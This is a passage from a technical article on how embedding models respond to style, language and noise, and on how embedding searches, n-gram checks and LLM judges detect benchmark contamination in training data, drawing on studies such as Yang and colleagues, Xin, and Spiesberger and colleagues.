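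The very poor robustness scores are hard to interpret. The main text gives negation and changed facts as examples of altered meaning, while the appendix lists only shuffled sentences and shuffled words. A document with shuffled sentences keeps most of its content, so a high similarity to the original is defensible. The paper also defines the score both as the share of documents for which the whole ordering holds and as an average over three separate comparisons. Under the second definition, a measure that always got one comparison right and the other two wrong would score 0.333, which is almost exactly what Levenshtein ratio scored on each type of document.

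The second test favours Jaccard similarity by design. If the inserted text is *p* times as long as the original, Goel and colleagues expect a similarity of

1 − *p*/(1 + *p*) = 1/(1 + *p*).

Suppose the original has *N* distinct words and the filler adds *pN* new ones. Jaccard similarity is then *N*/(*N* + *pN*), which is the same number. A contamination check needs something different, because a test question in a long web page is still there however much text surrounds it. Splitting training documents into pieces about as long as a test item would help more than choosing the measure that did best here.

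Lighter formatting changes seem to matter less. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) examined how strongly embeddings reflect an author's name, and found that changes to capitals, punctuation and accents typically altered this by less than 12 percent. In the same tests, conversational noise lowered cosine similarity by 20 to 40 percent relative to clean queries, with larger drops in French than in English. Models also differ in whether they are sensitive to extra spaces, according to *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025).

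Chatter around an unchanged request could therefore raise a diversity score, as arbitrary padding can. Correcting every typing error in the attacks before measuring them would also erase deliberate misspelling as a tactic. A contamination check has less reason to preserve errors, and without cleanup, a test question quoted in a rambling forum post could fall below the similarity threshold.

### Writing style

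General-purpose embedding models are poor at recognising style. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 models on 96 datasets, with tasks such as judging whether two texts share an author. LUAR-CRUD, a model trained to recognise authors, scored 50.8 out of 100 overall. The general-purpose Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 34.7, while a simple method that counts short sequences of characters, words and parts of speech scored 41.5. In one task, models had to match texts by style and ignore another text on the same topic. StyleDistance, a model trained to separate style from content, scored 44.0 on this task, compared with 23.1 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 14.6 for all-mpnet-base-v2.

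However, style can shift a model's embeddings even if the model is bad at identifying it. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) took 96 versions of one story about a bus journey and had three language models rewrite each in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. Embeddings from 13 models reflected the three writers' styles, and traces of those styles persisted in the imitations. In a two-dimensional projection of one model's embeddings, the three groups of imitations overlapped substantially because they shared a story, but the imitated styles still separated them a little.

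Sensitivity to topic and style also varies between models. In *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) built four groups of texts, one for each combination of constant or varied topic and constant or varied style. They then sorted each model's embeddings into four clusters and scored how well the clusters matched the groups, with 1 for a perfect match. Scores for 12 models ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 in French and from 0.43 to 0.75 in English. The best model in English, voyage-2, ranked seventh in French.

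Some of the diversity that personas add to attacks may therefore come from changes of voice. In a contamination check, a change of style can make a true duplicate look less similar to the original. Unrelated questions from the same exam publisher may also look somewhat alike because they share a house style.

### Language

*Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (Michail, Clematide and Sennrich, 2025) tests whether models place a sentence closer to its true translation than to a sentence that merely resembles that translation. The test uses German and French news sentences with known translations. For each translation, GPT-4 wrote four distractors, 18,928 in all, with similar words and structure but a different meaning. In a manual check of 200 distractors in each language, more than 98 percent met these requirements.

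A model succeeds if the original sentence is closer to its translation than to any of the four distractors, so guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. The researchers repeated the test after machine-translating all the sentences into English.

| Model | Training for retrieval | Success across languages (%) | Success after translation into English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | No | 94.4 | 91.8 |
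| paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base | No | 91.6 | 88.7 |
| multilingual-e5-large | Yes | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| gte-multilingual-base | Yes | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| multilingual-e5-base | Yes | 87.1 | 90.8 |

LaBSE, which specialises in matching translations, did best. The three models with retrieval training did slightly worse than the other two across languages, but this is weak evidence about the effect of training, because there were only five models and they also differed in size and data. The distractors are worded like the correct translation, but the original is in another language, so shared wording can't explain most of the errors. The errors suggest that the embeddings represent some meanings too coarsely.

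Michail and colleagues also examined 847 distractors that differed from the correct translation by one word. Replacing a proper noun lowered similarity more than replacing any other part of speech, in both languages and with every model. In a word problem, renaming a character doesn't affect the answer, but it could move the embedding more than changing a verb that alters the calculation.

The effect of language on measured attack diversity depends on the model. If a model was trained to place translations close together, translating attacks will add little to a set's measured diversity. A model trained mainly on English may place all foreign-language attacks far from the English ones, whatever their content. In a contamination check, the first kind of model is more likely to find translated test items. However, the success rates above measure only whether a translation ranks above four competitors,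 so they don't show that any particular threshold would catch it.

### How training decides what counts as close

Models built for different purposes learn from different pairs of texts.

| Purpose | Typical pair | What the training can teach the model to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A question and a passage that answers it | Differences in length and form |
| Paraphrase | Two sentences with the same meaning | Wording |
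| Translation | A sentence and its translation | Language |
| Style | Two texts by the same author | Topic, if the pairs are chosen to vary it |
| Code search | A description and a program that fits it | How the program does the task |

The style row needs its condition because authors tend to return to the same subjects. According to Rivera Soto and colleagues, LUAR learns from any texts by the same author, while another model, CISR, learns from texts by the same author on different topics. CISR and StyleDistance did best when the researchers compared authors' texts with no shared content. LUAR and a similar model did well when topic could help.

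None of these models is trained to recognise attack strategies. A retrieval model will not necessarily embed two role-play attacks close together if their requests differ. A code-search model may embed two programs close together because they solve the same problem, which would explain why switching to code models did not help count distinct approaches to mathematical problems. Paraphrase training is the closest match for detecting contamination, but it will not necessarily teach a model that one changed number matters more than ten changed words.

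Many people choose an embedding model by its rank on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which averages results over many tasks. Cao notes that retrieval, classification and clustering dominate the benchmark, and these mostly reward sensitivity to topic. Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that MTEB has no tasks specifically about style. Qwen3-Embedding-8B was among its top five models despite the poor style results above. In the *SAGE* tests, text-embedding-3-small was the best at grouping texts by topic on datasets from MTEB, but the worst at handling edits.

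MTEB's retrieval tasks also score only how a model ranks texts, so a high score does not mean that a fixed threshold or an average distance is meaningful.

### Separating types of unsafe prompts

An older study looked directly at harmful requests. In *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024), the researchers tested 11 embedding models on 939 unsafe prompts sorted into 12 types of harm, such as leaking personal information or spreading disinformation. Their score, Categorical Purity, is

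CP(*C*) = average over prompts in *C* of (nearest 10 prompts that belong to *C*) / 10,

where *C* is one type of harm. A score of 1 means that every prompt's ten nearest neighbours are of the same type. Larger categories have an advantage, since more of a prompt's neighbours will belong to them by chance.

Most models did well on privacy and stereotypes, where the prompts share obvious features, and badly on disinformation and hate speech, which cover many subjects. Here too, strong results on general tests did not guarantee a high score. Text-embedding-3-large and LLM2vec-Llama3 both do well on those tests but scored lower on average than ST5-Base, which has only 110 million parameters.

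Kim and colleagues also compared 250 unsafe prompts with similar but safe ones. They corrected the cosines for the average similarity of random prompts, as in the earlier section on anisotropy. The average similarity across the models was 0.36 for pairs that differed in figurative language and 0.59 for pairs that differed in context. One context pair consists of a question about how to steal a car in real life and the same question about a video game. A fictional setting moved the embeddings less than most of the other changes did, although such a setting can be what distinguishes one attack strategy from another.

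All the prompts were short, simple and in English, and none was a jailbreak. The 12 types also describe goals rather than strategies, so good separation would show only that an embedding model can measure the variety of harms.

### Do models agree about nearest neighbours?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 embedding models on five document collections. It used each model to compute the similarities between all texts, then measured how well these similarities matched across models on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models agreed fairly well, with average scores between 0.61 and 0.99.

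The models agreed much less when the researchers looked only at the ten texts closest to a query. The researchers used Jaccard similarity again, this time to compare lists of texts. Two lists of ten that share *m* texts score *m*/(20 − *m*). Most pairs of models scored below 0.5, meaning they shared six texts or fewer. On the largest collection, with 171,000 documents, text-embedding-3-large and its closest match scored only 0.18, or about three shared texts.

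Changing the embedding model may affect a contamination check more than a diversity score, especially on large collections, because the check relies on the nearest matches. Models may still agree about an obvious duplicate even when their nearest matches overlap little. Many passages can be about equally relevant to a query, and small differences between models will then reorder them. Disagreement is most likely to matter for borderline paraphrases.

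Diversity rankings can change too, as they did for some measures on the Wikipedia benchmark. In the following invented example, each attack has a goal, a strategy and a voice, and each model has fixed weights for these features that add up to 1. The cosine similarity of two attacks is the total weight of the features they share. The first model's weights are 0.6 for goal, 0.3 for strategy and 0.1 for voice. The four attacks in each set differ from one another in only one feature, so the set's mean pairwise distance is that feature's weight.

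| Invented attack set | Topic model 1 | Topic model 2 | Style model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four goals, one strategy, one voice | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| One goal, four strategies, one voice | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| One goal, one strategy, four voices | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The first topic model and the style model rank the sets in opposite orders. The second set has the most strategies, but no model ranks it first. The two topic models agree completely, and a tester who used only those two might see this as confirmation that the first set has the most strategies.

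When embedding models agree, a score is less likely to come from one model's quirks, but the models may still make the same error because they often share training data, training methods and underlying language models. All ten models tested on negation had trouble with it, and both models in the controlled comparison of attacks responded more to goals than to strategies.

Caspari and colleagues found that bge-large, UAE-Large and mxbai-embed-large had almost identical tables of similarities, with scores of 0.98 or 0.99, so repeating an analysis with all three adds little to running it with one. A better check would use models from different families and with different training objectives. If the models' rankings conflict, the tester can read the attacks to find out which features are responsible.

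## How well do embedding searches find reworded test items?

Embedding searches find many reworded test items that n-gram checks miss. They also return items that merely resemble a test item, and where real duplicates are rare, these false alarms can outnumber the duplicates by more than a hundred to one. Developers therefore often use cosine similarity only to pick out suspicious pairs, then have an LLM judge decide which are duplicates.

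### The steps of a search

An n-gram check fails on paraphrases because one changed word breaks every run of words that contains it. A 50-word question has 38 runs of 13 words, and changing the 13th, 26th and 39th words breaks all of them. A translation shares almost no runs with the original.

An embedding search, which avoids this problem, typically has three steps:

1. Split long training documents into pieces about as long as a test item, and remove boilerplate that recurs throughout the dataset.
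2. Embed the pieces and the test items, and find the *k* pieces closest to each test item.
3. Flag the pieces whose similarity is above a threshold, or show each retrieved pair to an LLM judge and ask whether the two items are the same question.

The version with a judge, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, is practical because the judge checks few pairs. Ten million training pieces and 1,000 test items form ten billion pairs, but with *k* = 20 the judge checks only 20,000. Yang and colleagues searched some public datasets with *k* = 1, which is enough to show that a test item has a duplicate. Cleaning the data takes a larger *k* because a popular question may occur many times. The judge can't catch a duplicate that the embedding search fails to retrieve, whatever the value of *k*.

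### The first detection test

Llama 2 13B scored 85.9 percent on MMLU after training on reworded test questions and 80.9 percent after training on Chinese translations of the questions and options. Yang and colleagues then tested which methods could detect such questions.

They took three MMLU subjects and built 200 pairs of questions for each test. In 100 pairs, one question was a reworded version of the other, and the other 100 pairs were random. They tried two embedding models with a similarity threshold of 0.5. The scores are F1 scores,

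F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of duplicates found, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of duplicates missed. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Method | Algebra, English | Algebra, Chinese | Sociology, English | Sociology, Chinese | US history, English | US history, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of 10 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| multi-qa-MiniLM | 0.985 | 0.179 | 0.985 | 0.020 | 0.805 | 0 |
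| distiluse-multilingual | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.985 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Embedding search and LLM judge | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

The first row has zeros because the researchers kept only rewordings that an n-gram check did not flag. The multi-qa model was good at finding English paraphrases but missed nearly all the translations, which the multilingual model found.

The 0.111 for US history reflects missed duplicates rather than an excess of false alarms, since a detector that flagged all 200 pairs would score 200/300 = 0.667. On exact copies of the history questions, the same model scored 0.990, which is consistent with finding all 100 copies and raising two false alarms. If it also raised two false alarms on the paraphrases, a score of 0.111 means it found about 6 of the 100.

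But the model scored 0.985 on the Chinese versions, which means it found about 99 of them. A model that recognises a history question in Chinese ought to recognise it in reworded English, and Yang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. It could come from something unusual about the reworded history questions or from a mistake in the table, so the low score on those questions is weak evidence against embedding searches.

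The n-gram check also raised false alarms. It scored 0.816 on exact copies of the history questions, which corresponds to about 45 false alarms in 100 random pairs, probably because the questions share stock phrases or source passages.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems in Python. Embeddings from multi-qa-MiniLM scored 0.938 on solutions reworded in Python, but only 0.774 on translations into C and 0.788 on translations into JavaScript. Embeddings from CodeLlama, a language model for code, scored lower on all three, with 0.438 on C. The judge scored at least 0.974 each time.

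### Why these scores don't carry over to real data

Random pairs are easy to reject, but a real search returns the most similar items in the whole training set, so the unrelated items it returns are the hardest to tell apart from duplicates. Suppose the similarities of unrelated pairs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Only about 1 pair in 740 exceeds 0.5, so a sample of 100 random pairs will probably contain none. A search that compares one test question with a million unrelated training items will find about 1,350 above 0.5.

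The test sets also contained as many duplicates as non-duplicates, which hides the effect of the base rate (the share of items that are duplicates). On 100 duplicates and 100 other items, a hypothetical detector that finds 95 percent of duplicates and wrongly flags 5 percent of other items would correctly flag 95 items and wrongly flag 5, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) would be 95 percent.

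Now suppose that only 4 training items in 10,000 are duplicates. The detector finds 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 of them on average and wrongly flags 0.05 × 9,996 ≈ 500 others. Its precision is

3.8 / (3.8 + 499.8) ≈ 0.75 percent.

Deleting every flagged item would remove about 130 legitimate items for each duplicate. Precision is acceptable only when the false-alarm rate is extremely low.

| Non-duplicates wrongly flagged | False alarms per 10,000 items | Precision |
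|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.75% |
| 1% | 100 | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 28% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 79% |

A test with 100 random pairs is too small to distinguish the last three rows. Even a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of raising no false alarms on it.

### No threshold suits every subject

Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate, but the right threshold depends on the subject. Yang and colleagues plotted the similarities between questions within each MMLU subject. A threshold of 0.8 could pick out reworded algebra questions but would miss many reworded sociology questions. A threshold of 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. The right threshold also depends on the embedding model, since anisotropic models give even unrelated texts high cosine similarities.

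Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, found false matches while building a cybersecurity model at Cisco. Security texts share so much terminology that their embeddings are close together by default. The team also suspected that embedding models had seen too little security text to make fine distinctions. In one false match with a similarity above 0.75, the test question is about the security risk of comparing two strings with the wrong operator, and the training item is about the difference between two JavaScript comparison operators. The team raised the threshold to 0.8 and had an LLM judge check some of the matches.

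The table shows how many test items had at least one match in a training set, first by similarity alone and then after the judge's check. CyberMetric-500 and CTIBench-RCM are cybersecurity tests.

| Benchmark | Training set | Matched by similarity (%) | Confirmed by the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Tülu 3 | 83.0 | 4.4 |
| HumanEval | Tülu 3 | 100.0 | 46.3 |
| CyberMetric-500 | Tülu 3 | 28.0 | 0.6 |
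| GSM8K | OpenOrca | 90.6 | 0.8 |
| CTIBench-RCM | Primus-Reasoning | 91.5 | 74.9 |
| MATH | Open-Platypus | 99.8 | 91.0 |

The last two training sets contain material from these benchmarks, as their makers had disclosed. By similarity alone, OpenOrca looks as contaminated with GSM8K as Primus-Reasoning does with CTIBench-RCM, but the judge confirmed almost none of the OpenOrca matches. The judge saw only some of the matches, so the confirmed shares may be too low, but only an enormous undercount would explain the difference between the two.

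The most direct test of thresholds is *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026), which compares 16 open collections of maths problems, about 1.67 million items in total, with six benchmarks. Two reviewers labelled 594 candidate pairs without seeing their similarity scores. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the pairs, then settled the rest. A pair counted as contamination if the two problems were the same or if the training item revealed the solution. The same problem with different numbers did not count.

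Xin kept three collections and a share of the test questions separate to test whether a rule that works on one group of data also works on another. Recall here is the share of known duplicates among the candidates that the rule catches. All figures are percentages.

| Rule for removing an item | Precision, 13 collections | Recall, 13 collections | Precision, 3 held-out collections | Recall, 3 held-out collections |
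|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100 | 9 | 100 | 7 |
| Word overlap | 18 | 26 | 70 | 30 |
| Word overlap, or cosine ≥ 0.80 | 5 | 100 | 16 | 99 |
| Word overlap, or cosine ≥ 0.90 | 22 | 67 | 67 | 88 |
| Word overlap, or cosine ≥ 0.95 | 21 | 39 | 82 | 63 |
| Word overlap, or cosine ≥ 0.98 | 21 | 32 | 70 | 30 |
| Rule with an LLM judge | 95 | 99 | 98 | 98 |

Before seeing any labels, Xin decided to use the lowest threshold with a precision of at least 90 percent on the 13 collections, counting uncertain pairs as mistakes. No threshold came close to that precision. In a separate check of 80 training items, the 0.80 cosine rule removed 59, 52 of them wrongly.

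The word-overlap rule is partly responsible for the failure to reach 90 percent precision, because every cosine rule also removes whatever that rule removes. In the 13 collections, Xin's figures imply about 235 real duplicates among the candidates, while word overlap alone produced 285 false alarms. Even with a perfect embedding search, the combined rule would have had a precision of only 235/520, or 45 percent.

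The matches that embeddings add are therefore more informative. At a threshold of 0.95, embeddings add about 31 duplicates and 63 false alarms in the 13 collections, a precision of about 33 percent. In the held-out collections, they add about 139 duplicates and 5 false alarms, a precision of about 97 percent. These are rough estimates from small samples, but the gap is wide enough that a threshold tuned on one set of maths problems is a poor guide to another.

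The best threshold can be very different for other subjects. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a study of fact-checking, two annotators labelled 180 claims as contaminated or not. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the embedding model Xin used, the best threshold was about 0.6, and nearly one classification in five was still wrong.

### Letting a judge decide

The judge-based rule in the table above did much better than any threshold. It accepts exact matches, uses the judge's verdict where there is one, and applies strict similarity and overlap rules to the remaining pairs. Across all 16 collections, it removed 1,314 items, compared with 16,067 for the rule with a cosine of 0.80. Its high recall applies only to duplicates that the first search returned as candidates.

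*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline of the same kind for Nvidia's post-training data. The pipeline splits each text into overlapping 512-byte pieces and compares two texts by the highest cosine similarity between their pieces, so a test question inside a longer text can still match. For each test question, it shortlists about 20 training samples by embedding similarity and n-gram overlap. A pair goes to the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, if its cosine similarity is at least 0.75 or if the sample contains at least half of the question's n-grams. The judge labels the relationship and rates its severity from 0 to 4. The developers remove samples that have a contaminating label and a rating of 3 or 4.

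The researchers tested the pipeline on altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. The unrelated items came from other benchmarks in the same field, which makes them harder to reject than randomly paired items. The judge was a different model from the one that altered the questions, so it couldn't recognise its own phrasing.

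On Terminal-Bench, n-gram overlap found 26.3 percent of the altered questions, a cosine threshold of 0.85 found 61.2 percent, and the judge found 87.5 percent. On GPQA, the judge found 79.1 percent. It wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated items. At that rate, the hypothetical training set with 4 duplicates in 10,000 items would produce about one false alarm for every four duplicates found. But one false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and a real search also has to rule out the closest look-alikes from millions of training items.

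Detection varied with the type of alteration. The table gives the share of altered questions that at least one of the three methods found.

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translation | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2 | 68.8 |
| Problem made more general | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Words deleted | 67.1 | 55.3 |

Some of the misses are debatable, because a question that has lost most of its words may no longer be the same question.

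In the real training data, the judge rated only about 3 percent of the pairs that passed the first filter as severe contamination. By that standard, deleting everything that passed would have been wrong most of the time. The developers removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09 percent of the data. These included maths problems translated into Chinese, some of which asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Any contaminated sample that the first filter misses stays in the data, because the judge never checks it.

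A judge also has to be told what counts as contamination, and the developers disagree about whether to include problems that differ only in their numbers. Nvidia tells its judge to count a problem as contaminating if it needs the same method with different values, although Nvidia removes a sample only if the judge also finds it severe. Xin counts such problems as legitimate training data. Some of the 52 wrong removals might therefore be correct under Nvidia's definition, and the two studies' precision figures are not directly comparable.

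### What developers do in practice

According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), n-gram matching is still the usual method because it is simple and works on very large datasets. Recent versions use more refined rules than a fixed limit of 13 tokens. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI built a tool called decon, which samples n-grams at regular intervals through each training document and looks them up in an index of test items. It then scores the overlap, giving rare n-grams more weight.

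A standard weight of this kind is ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of documents and *n* is the number that contain the n-gram. Suppose a test question has four n-grams, two common ones with a weight of 2 each and two rare ones with a weight of 9 each. A document that shares only the common ones has an overlap of 4/22, or 0.18, instead of the unweighted 0.5. The Olmo developers concentrated on the later part of training because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end.

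Other developers have adopted the tool. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models trained on up to 22 trillion tokens, used it with runs of eight tokens and removed 88,625 documents in its main cleanup. About 172,000 of the 197,149 matches were nearly exact copies. The paper acknowledges that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items, so the contamination rates it reports, at most 0.026 percent of any dataset, do not include these items. The same limitation applies to *FLUX* (2026), which found 243 contaminated documents in about 62 million.

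Instead of using weighting to deal with stock phrases, Microsoft's developers gave the check a list of common 13-word runs to ignore (*Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024). The list includes standard layouts of true-or-false answer options, like the one that made two unrelated algebra questions match.

Developers more often use embeddings to search the smaller datasets used after pretraining. *IronLLM* (2026) searched its pretraining data with weighted runs of five tokens and its fine-tuning data with embeddings. Pairs with a cosine above 0.8 went to an LLM judge and then to a person. *Optimsyn* (2026) removed items at a cosine of 0.85 without any further check. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), which presents a model for formal mathematical proofs, automatically removed only confirmed exact matches and left approximate ones for manual review.

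Removing matches without review can discard many uncontaminated examples. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists a multilingual dataset that lost 60,367 of its 346,751 examples, or 17.4 percent, to matching against benchmarks. The developers attribute most of this loss to false positives, which they describe as common in multilingual data.

*Tulu 3* (2024) compared n-grams with embeddings and chose n-grams, because embeddings made it hard to distinguish real paraphrases from texts of the same general kind. Matching runs of eight tokens also caught maths problems that differed only in their numbers, which the team wanted to count as contamination. The difficulty with embeddings fits the later results, but the paper does not report combining embeddings with a judge.

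The n-gram check left many matches in the Tülu 3 data. In the earlier table, the judge confirmed matches for 46.3 percent of HumanEval. Some of these may not be leaks. One HumanEval problem is to sum the numbers from 1 to *n*, and Yang and colleagues found the same exercise in another training set, CodeAlpaca. Two people could easily write that exercise independently, but training on it gives a model the same practice whether or not it was copied.

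### Matching word by word

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) extends n-gram matching by giving each word a vector and looking for sequences of similar words in the same order. The search starts with words similar to the first word of the query and discards those that don't occur in the corpus. It then adds candidates for the second word, discards the two-word sequences that don't occur, and repeats this for each remaining word. Discarding early keeps the number of candidates manageable, and most searches of a 1.4-trillion-token corpus take less than 0.3 seconds.

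If *c_i* is the cosine similarity between the *i*-th words of two sequences of equal length, the sequences have a similarity of

1 − log_β(Σ(β^(1 − *c_i*) − 1) + 1), with β = 10,000.

The sequence's score stays close to the lowest word similarity. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the word similarities are 0.63 and 0.85, and the sequence scores 0.62. One badly matched word is therefore enough to prevent a match, whereas it may barely affect a whole-text embedding. Inserted and deleted words also lower the score, though words like "the" lower it less.

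Yoneda and colleagues looked for contamination by checking whether each sequence of ten tokens in a test question had a match in the corpus with a similarity of at least 0.6. They flagged the question if at least 80 percent of its sequences had a match. In a sample of 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, exact matching flagged 338, and their softer search added 36. The researchers inspected all 36 and judged 29 to be real matches. Of these, 18 had small changes such as an added comma, and the other 11 were the same problem with different numbers. Under Xin's definition, only the 18 would count, which would lower the precision of the additional matches from 81 to 50 percent.

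Either figure is far better than the 5 to 16 percent that Xin measured with a cosine threshold of 0.80, but the search covers a narrower range of rewording. It compares individual words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". The reworded duck problem contains changes of this kind, such as "morning meal" for "breakfast". Yoneda and colleagues checked the questions their search flagged but did not measure how many paraphrases it missed.

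## What does a search of real training data show about similarity and contamination?

The searches described so far mostly looked for rewordings of test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked for any training text that would teach a model how to solve a test item. The researchers searched Olmo 3's training data, from which its developers had already removed runs of words that matched test items. They still report duplicates for every problem in one programming benchmark and for 77.5 percent of the problems in another. They also measured how often a given cosine similarity indicates a duplicate, and whether training on duplicates raises scores.

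### What counted as a duplicate

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test item if it states the same task in any wording, or a more general task whose solution would also solve the test item. They do not count a text that solves only part of the test item or merely shares a common technique with it. As a final check, they ask an LLM judge whether the training problem provides "significant algorithmic insight" for a major part of the test problem.

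The programming benchmarks were MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and CodeForces, a set of competition problems. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that computes the volume of a sphere. Its duplicate is a C function that uses the same formula but returns the wrong volume because C rounds 4/3 down to 1. Another exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of zeros and ones in any stretch of a binary string. The judge matched it to the problem of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The two problems are the same if every 0 counts as 1 and every 1 as −1, but a model still has to make that substitution.

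The researchers had a language model sort 2,350 of the duplicates by form.

| Form of duplicate | CodeForces (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Another programming language | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| Another natural language | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Complementary problem | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| More general problem | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2 | 42.9 |

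The top four rows are restatements of the test item. They make up about 27 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 30 percent of the MBPP duplicates. Most of the rest would not count under Xin's definition, which requires the same problem or a text that reveals its solution.

### Duplicates at each level of similarity

Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 GB of text, consisting of a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data and all the data used to turn the base model into an assistant. They embedded the text with llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which took two days on eight high-end graphics processors, and compared each test item with roughly 350 million texts.

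To see how similarity relates to duplication, the researchers randomly sampled texts from the 0.1 percent most similar to each test item and had the judge label them.

| Cosine similarity | Share of pairs that were duplicates |
|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | Under 1% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | Rises steeply |
| Above 0.8 | 60 to 85% |

Being among the closest 0.1 percent is therefore weak evidence by itself that a pair is a duplicate. Almost none of the pairs at the bottom of that group were duplicates, and even at the top, 15 to 40 percent were not duplicates. The estimates for similarities above 0.8 are also imprecise, because few pairs were that similar.

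Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a practical similarity threshold between 0.5 and 0.6. About 40 percent of the sampled MBPP pairs were duplicates, but few pairs exceeded 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would have missed most of the duplicates. In Xin's maths data, the same threshold mostly produced false alarms. The two studies used different embedding models, subjects and definitions, and any of these differences could change how likely a pair with a given similarity is to be a duplicate.

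### How many test items had duplicates?

The researchers then had the 100 most similar texts for each programming problem checked. They also searched for two reasoning benchmarks, ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles) and the murder mysteries from MuSR.

| Benchmark | Test items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 257 | Duplicates for 100% of items |
| CodeForces | 468 | Duplicates for 77.5% |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 | Exact copies for at least 49.5% |
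| MuSR | 250 | No duplicates, highest similarity about 0.40 |

Checking only the single most similar text lowers the figures to 90 percent for MBPP and 28.4 percent for CodeForces. Even the full search covers only the 100 most similar texts from a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data. If a problem had ten duplicates scattered through the full pretraining corpus, there would be only a 10 percent chance that the sample included any of them.

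The ZebraLogic copies are the least debatable finding because they do not depend on a broad definition. They were in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the final stage of training. During that stage, the model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 percent. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute this rise to the copies, though they did not retrain the model without them.

They also surveyed what developers disclose about decontamination. Every method described in the model releases they examined matches text. DeepSeek-R1's method looks for matching runs of 10 words or tokens, and Claude Opus 4.5's looks for runs of 20. Google mentions a semantic filter for Gemini 2.5 but doesn't describe it.

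Text matching would probably miss most of the duplicates found in this search. The Olmo developers had already filtered the data, so easily matched duplicates were less likely to remain. Text matching also can't recognise a different problem that uses the same algorithm, which was the most common kind of duplicate for both programming benchmarks.

### The judge's errors

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled a sample of pairs by hand and ran the judge ten times on each pair. The table gives the share of the judge's answers that were wrong in a way that changes the count.

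| Type of pair | Error | CodeForces (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problem covers the test problem as a special case | Rejected | 30.4 | 16.5 |
| Training problem covers only part of the test problem | Accepted | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Unrelated problems | Accepted | 0 | 4.5 |

The judge missed more duplicates than it invented, and Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their rates are too low. This is reasonable for the share of *pairs* that are duplicates. The share of *test items* with at least one duplicate is different, because a single false alarm among 100 texts is enough to count an item as contaminated. If the judge wrongly accepted 4.5 percent of unrelated texts, independently of one another, an MBPP exercise with no duplicates at all would still have a

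1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent

chance of appearing contaminated. The 4.5 percent comes from only 20 pairs, so one or two odd ones may account for it. The MBPP result doesn't depend on this anyway, since an average of 40 duplicates per 100 sampled texts is far more than false alarms could produce.

The CodeForces result is less certain, because its problems had only a few duplicates each. The researchers trained a smaller classifier on the judge's labels, and it wrongly accepted 3 of 384 non-duplicates. At that rate, a set of 100 non-duplicates has a 54 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. An earlier version of the paper, *soft contamination*, on co-author Gavin Leech's website, describes a second check of flagged pairs by a stronger model, which should have removed some of these errors. The 77.5 percent figure depends heavily on that check.

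### Does training on duplicates raise scores?

To find out whether duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training examples.

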